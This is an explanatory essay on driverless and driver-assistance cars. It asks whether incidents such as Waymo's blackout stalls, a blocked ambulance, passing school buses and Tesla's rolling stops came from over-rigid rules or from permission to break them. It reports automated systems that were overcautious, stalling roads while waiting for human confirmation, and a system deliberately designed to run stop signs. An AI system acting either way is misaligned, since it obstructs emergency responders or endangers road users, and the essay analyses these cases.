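A small shortage of remote staff can cause long waits. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive, after an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front. Philip Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, said that engineers often program automated vehicles to stop and request help when uncertain, which becomes a problem when thousands of them do it.

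Waymo accepted that the design had contributed. A company representative told the city's supervisors that the scale of the blackout had combined with "our system's cautious approach" to dark signals, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo has since set up an alert for surges in requests and can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer. It says the cars will cross junctions with dark signals "more decisively".

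This is the best-documented case of a fleet that was too rigid, but it is weak evidence against strict traffic rules. The rule the cars were following already allowed them to cross a dark junction after stopping. They got stuck because the company wanted a human to confirm that the rule applied. A lower penalty for violations wouldn't have got them moving. A penalty that grew with every minute they blocked a junction might have, if it could override the wait for confirmation.

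The update also shows that a car can drive more assertively without breaking traffic rules. A car that crosses a dark junction without asking for help is more assertive than one that waits, but it follows the same rule. If a robotaxi pulls out more boldly than it used to, that doesn't by itself mean its maker has relaxed a traffic rule.

The blackout is a bigger warning for designs that require a human to approve each violation, because they depend on remote staff in the same way.

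### Blocked ambulances

On 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire in central Austin, Texas. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance. The Austin Chronicle, which quotes an emergency services commander's account, reports that the ambulance took another route. A police officer then got into the car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026).

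According to Waymo's explanation, reported by CarPro, a passenger had summoned the car, which came to a blocked road, began a U-turn, and yielded when it met the emergency vehicles. The head of the local ambulance service said that the brief delay hadn't affected what happened to the victims, since more than 20 emergency units had responded.

Other cars may also have blocked first responders. In a letter about safety data, Senator Markey's office (2026) cites an April report from Spectrum News. According to its headline, five Waymos blocked first responders.

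A car should normally yield to an ambulance, but if it stops halfway through a U-turn, it can block the whole street. If the planner rejected every trajectory that kept moving near an ambulance, it was harmfully rigid, and a penalty for obstructing emergency vehicles might have made the car finish its turn. So might a better prediction of where the ambulance was heading. It isn't clear from Waymo's explanation which of the two was missing.

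Pedestrians can also immobilise a car by standing around it. The car then stays still because it is constrained not to hit people, so changing the penalties for traffic violations would not get it moving.

By July 2026, NHTSA (2026) had identified a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. In a letter to developers, the agency described cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove straight into emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month about how they would fix this.

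The letter covers opposite kinds of failure, from blocking an ambulance, which may be too cautious, to driving into a fire scene, which clearly isn't. Much of the pattern consists of cars failing to recognise what was in front of them, so it doesn't prove that driverless cars follow rules too strictly, as someone who read only the headline might conclude.

State and city officials have focused on the obstruction of emergency responders, whatever its cause. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In San Francisco, a supervisor has proposed fines for companies whose cars obstruct responders, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Fines would give companies a reason to raise the penalty for obstruction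 in their cars' planners, but companies could also respond by paying for better detection.

### Rolling stops and red lights

The clearest example of a deliberate violation in ordinary driving comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches and must be ready to take over. An early version let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, but only on roads with low speed limits and only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles and turned off the rolling stops with a software update. Its recall report mentioned no known crashes or injuries.

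Tesla had decided, as many human drivers do, that a full stop wasn't worth the time when the junction looked empty, so the car would roll through even if nobody on board was in a hurry. This supports the worry that companies allowed to break rules will do so for convenience. It also shows that a regulator can quickly reverse such a decision when the company has documented it as a named feature with a list of conditions.

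The reasons Tesla's cars have broken other rules are less clear. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD that covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The agency had 58 reports of violations, including driving through red lights and driving against the direction of traffic during a lane change (Reuters, *US probes driver assistance software in 2.9 million Tesla vehicles*, 2025). The reports include 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Insurance Journal, 2025).

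Those figures show more harm than in any of the other cases, but they don't show that Tesla let its cars run red lights. The cars may have missed the lights or matched them to the wrong lane. NHTSA told Tesla in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it would assess how accurately FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings, and how appropriately it responds to them. In January 2026, the agency gave Tesla more time to answer some of its questions, and in June, Senator Markey's office still described NHTSA's investigations of the company as ongoing.

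Another investigation of FSD concerns a suspected perception defect, which no penalty for traffic violations would correct. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into crashes in poor visibility, which covers about 3.2 million Teslas. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the suspected defect is that the system fails to detect when its view has deteriorated and doesn't warn the driver properly.

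A single crash seldom reveals why a car broke a traffic rule. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports on a New Jersey crash that killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on when the car ran the stop sign, but they don't show whether the software failed to detect the sign or detected it and drove on. Either way, a human driver was also supposed to be watching, so the violation involved a lapse by the driver as well as by the software.

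### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo drove around a stopped bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

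In November 2025, the Austin school district reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated its software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo refused to suspend its service. It finished installing another update on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

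In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, so the software must have had a rule about school buses. The company also mentioned features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. If one of those features made the cars move, the software wrongly gave it priority over the school bus rule, and the right repair would have been a larger penalty for passing a school bus or a higher rank for that rule. Alternatively, the software may have wrongly classified the bus as having finished loading.

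In another incident, on 12 January 2026, the car's software handled its uncertainty well and a person made the mistake. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB is still investigating.

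In San Francisco, Waymo's cars waited for answers that came late, and in Austin this car acted on an answer that was wrong.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning. People break this rule too, so the number of Waymo's violations means little without a comparison. By March 2026, the Austin district had issued Waymo 25 tickets since August. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". This is a little unfair, because it compares individual drivers with a whole fleet. A fairer measure would be violations per bus encountered, which nobody has published. Still, he had a point, because a fault in shared software stays in every car until the company repairs it.

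Waymo's software fix may not have worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the recall had fixed the problem (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents the agency counted happened after the update of 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

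Most of the incidents happened after the update, which shows that the update didn't end the problem, but not that it made things worse. If NHTSA counted incidents over a longer period after the update than before it, most could have come afterward even if the rate fell. The agency hasn't published its total, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the incidents behind the decision. Three Waymos had entered a section of Highway 101 closed for construction. On Highway 280, another tried to pass highway patrol officers carrying out a traffic break, in which a patrol car holds back the vehicles behind it.

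Waymo then filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. They cover 3,871 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said that a car may "inadvertently" enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, and that it knew of no resulting collisions or injuries. In November it was still developing the repair for closed lanes, but it had reportedly already installed the one for directed traffic.

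It is more likely that the software failed to recognise the situation in these incidents than that it had too much freedom to break rules. During a traffic break, the signs and lane markings are the same as usual, and only the behaviour of the police patrol car forbids passing. A planner without a rule for this treats the patrol car as a slow vehicle with an open lane beside it. Similarly, if the car's sensors miss the cones, the planner treats a closed lane as open. In both cases, the planner would calculate a penalty of zero for the manoeuvre.

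Waymo's ban from California freeways will stay in force until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The company has also paused freeway rides in every other market. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already stopped them in California once in 2026.

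### Which danger is greater?

The table sorts the main cases by their most likely cause.

| Case | Vehicles | Most likely cause | Could a different penalty have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo stalls in the blackout | 829 in the area | Design choice: waiting for confirmation | Perhaps, if it was for blocking the road |
| Ambulance blocked in Austin | 1, or 5 by a later count | Unclear | Perhaps |
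| Tesla rolling stops | Nearly 54,000 recalled | Design choice | Yes |
| Tesla red lights and wrong-way driving | 2.9 million under investigation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tesla crashes in poor visibility | 3.2 million under investigation | Perception | No |
| Waymo moving off beside school buses | 3,067 recalled | Unclear, possibly two competing rules | Perhaps |
| Waymo passing a school bus on 12 January 2026 | 1 | Wrong answer from a remote worker | No |
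| Waymo in closed freeway lanes | 3 | Perception or a missing rule | No |
| Waymo and the traffic break | 1 | Probably a missing rule | No |

Only two of the nine are clearly design choices. Waymo made its cars too hesitant at dark junctions, while Tesla made its cars not cautious enough at stop signs. The hesitation did more documented harm, since it delayed an ambulance and firefighters, whereas Tesla reported no injuries from rolling stops. But one evening in one city can't show which danger is greater in general, especially because the blackout put unusual strain on the whole fleet.

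More of these incidents came from cars that misread a scene, or had no rule for it, than from cars that followed a rule too strictly or had permission to break one. To prevent more of them, a company would probably gain more from better recognition of cones, patrol cars and flashing lights than from better penalties for breaking rules.

### What the crash rates add

Companies answer such incidents with their overall safety records. When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a figure quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That is about 92 per cent fewer. Waymo's own researchers make these comparisons. They divide crashes by the miles the cars have driven without a human driver, then compare that rate with one for human drivers, based on crash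 and mileage records from the areas where Waymo operates.

Tesla's claims are weaker. Its executives have described a car using FSD as ten times safer than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk has shown a chart with 85 per cent fewer crashes. Senator Markey's office, drawing on a Reuters investigation, lists several problems with the company's method:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but counted other people's crashes if a vehicle had to be towed, which includes many milder ones.
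- It compared its fairly new cars with all cars on American roads, many of which are older and lack modern safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data that cars transmit automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter.

Comparing a car's airbag crashes with human drivers' crashes that require towing can make the car look safer than it is. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes that require towing per ten million miles, and airbags deploy in four of them. A car with the same record would also have four airbag crashes, but comparing those four with the human drivers' ten would suggest a 60 per cent improvement. Tesla's figures are also hard to interpret because they measure the software and an attentive human driver together.

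Even a sound crash rate wouldn't settle the argument about permitted violations, because it excludes cars that pass a school bus without hitting anybody or delay an ambulance, even if the patient dies. Waymo's low rate is compatible with strict rules, generous exceptions or well-chosen penalties, since its cars also have better all-round vision than people and never drive drunk. The rate is, however, evidence against the idea that these incidents show the cars are generally dangerous drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that similarly found that robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency services and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

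### What companies don't report

Federal rules require companies to report crashes involving their automated systems to NHTSA, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far these drive, as Senator Markey's office points out. The rules also do not cover traffic violations, sudden stops or stalled cars that block an ambulance. The national data therefore include rule-breaking and overly rigid driving only when they end in a crash, which limits how well officials can compare the two.

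Tesla routinely withholds details from its crash records as confidential business information, and the senator's office says it is the only company that does so. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on, but the redactions limit what anyone can learn about the causes.

Stalls are just as hard to count. In 2023, San Francisco's agencies objected that California had let Waymo start a commercial service without requiring it to report how often its cars obstructed the streets. After the blackout, Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 stops, but it still treats its regular stoppage data as confidential. At a city hearing in March, its representatives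 declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Public knowledge of these incidents therefore depends on how each city records them. Austin has a public dashboard, which listed 172 incidents involving Waymos between July 2024 and March 2026, and its school buses carry cameras that record passing cars. A city with neither might appear to have no incidents even if it had just as many.

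The largest gap in this evidence is how the planners work, because companies don't publish their cost functions. None of these cases involves a car known to use Tummala and Inclezan's penalties, the ranked planner by Halder and colleagues, or any other published framework. Tesla's rolling stop had a list of conditions, so it looks more like an exception than a penalty, but a planner with a small penalty for not stopping at stop signs could have driven the same way. So could a planner that had learned from recordings of human drivers, and its engineers might not be able to trace the rolling stop to any single number.
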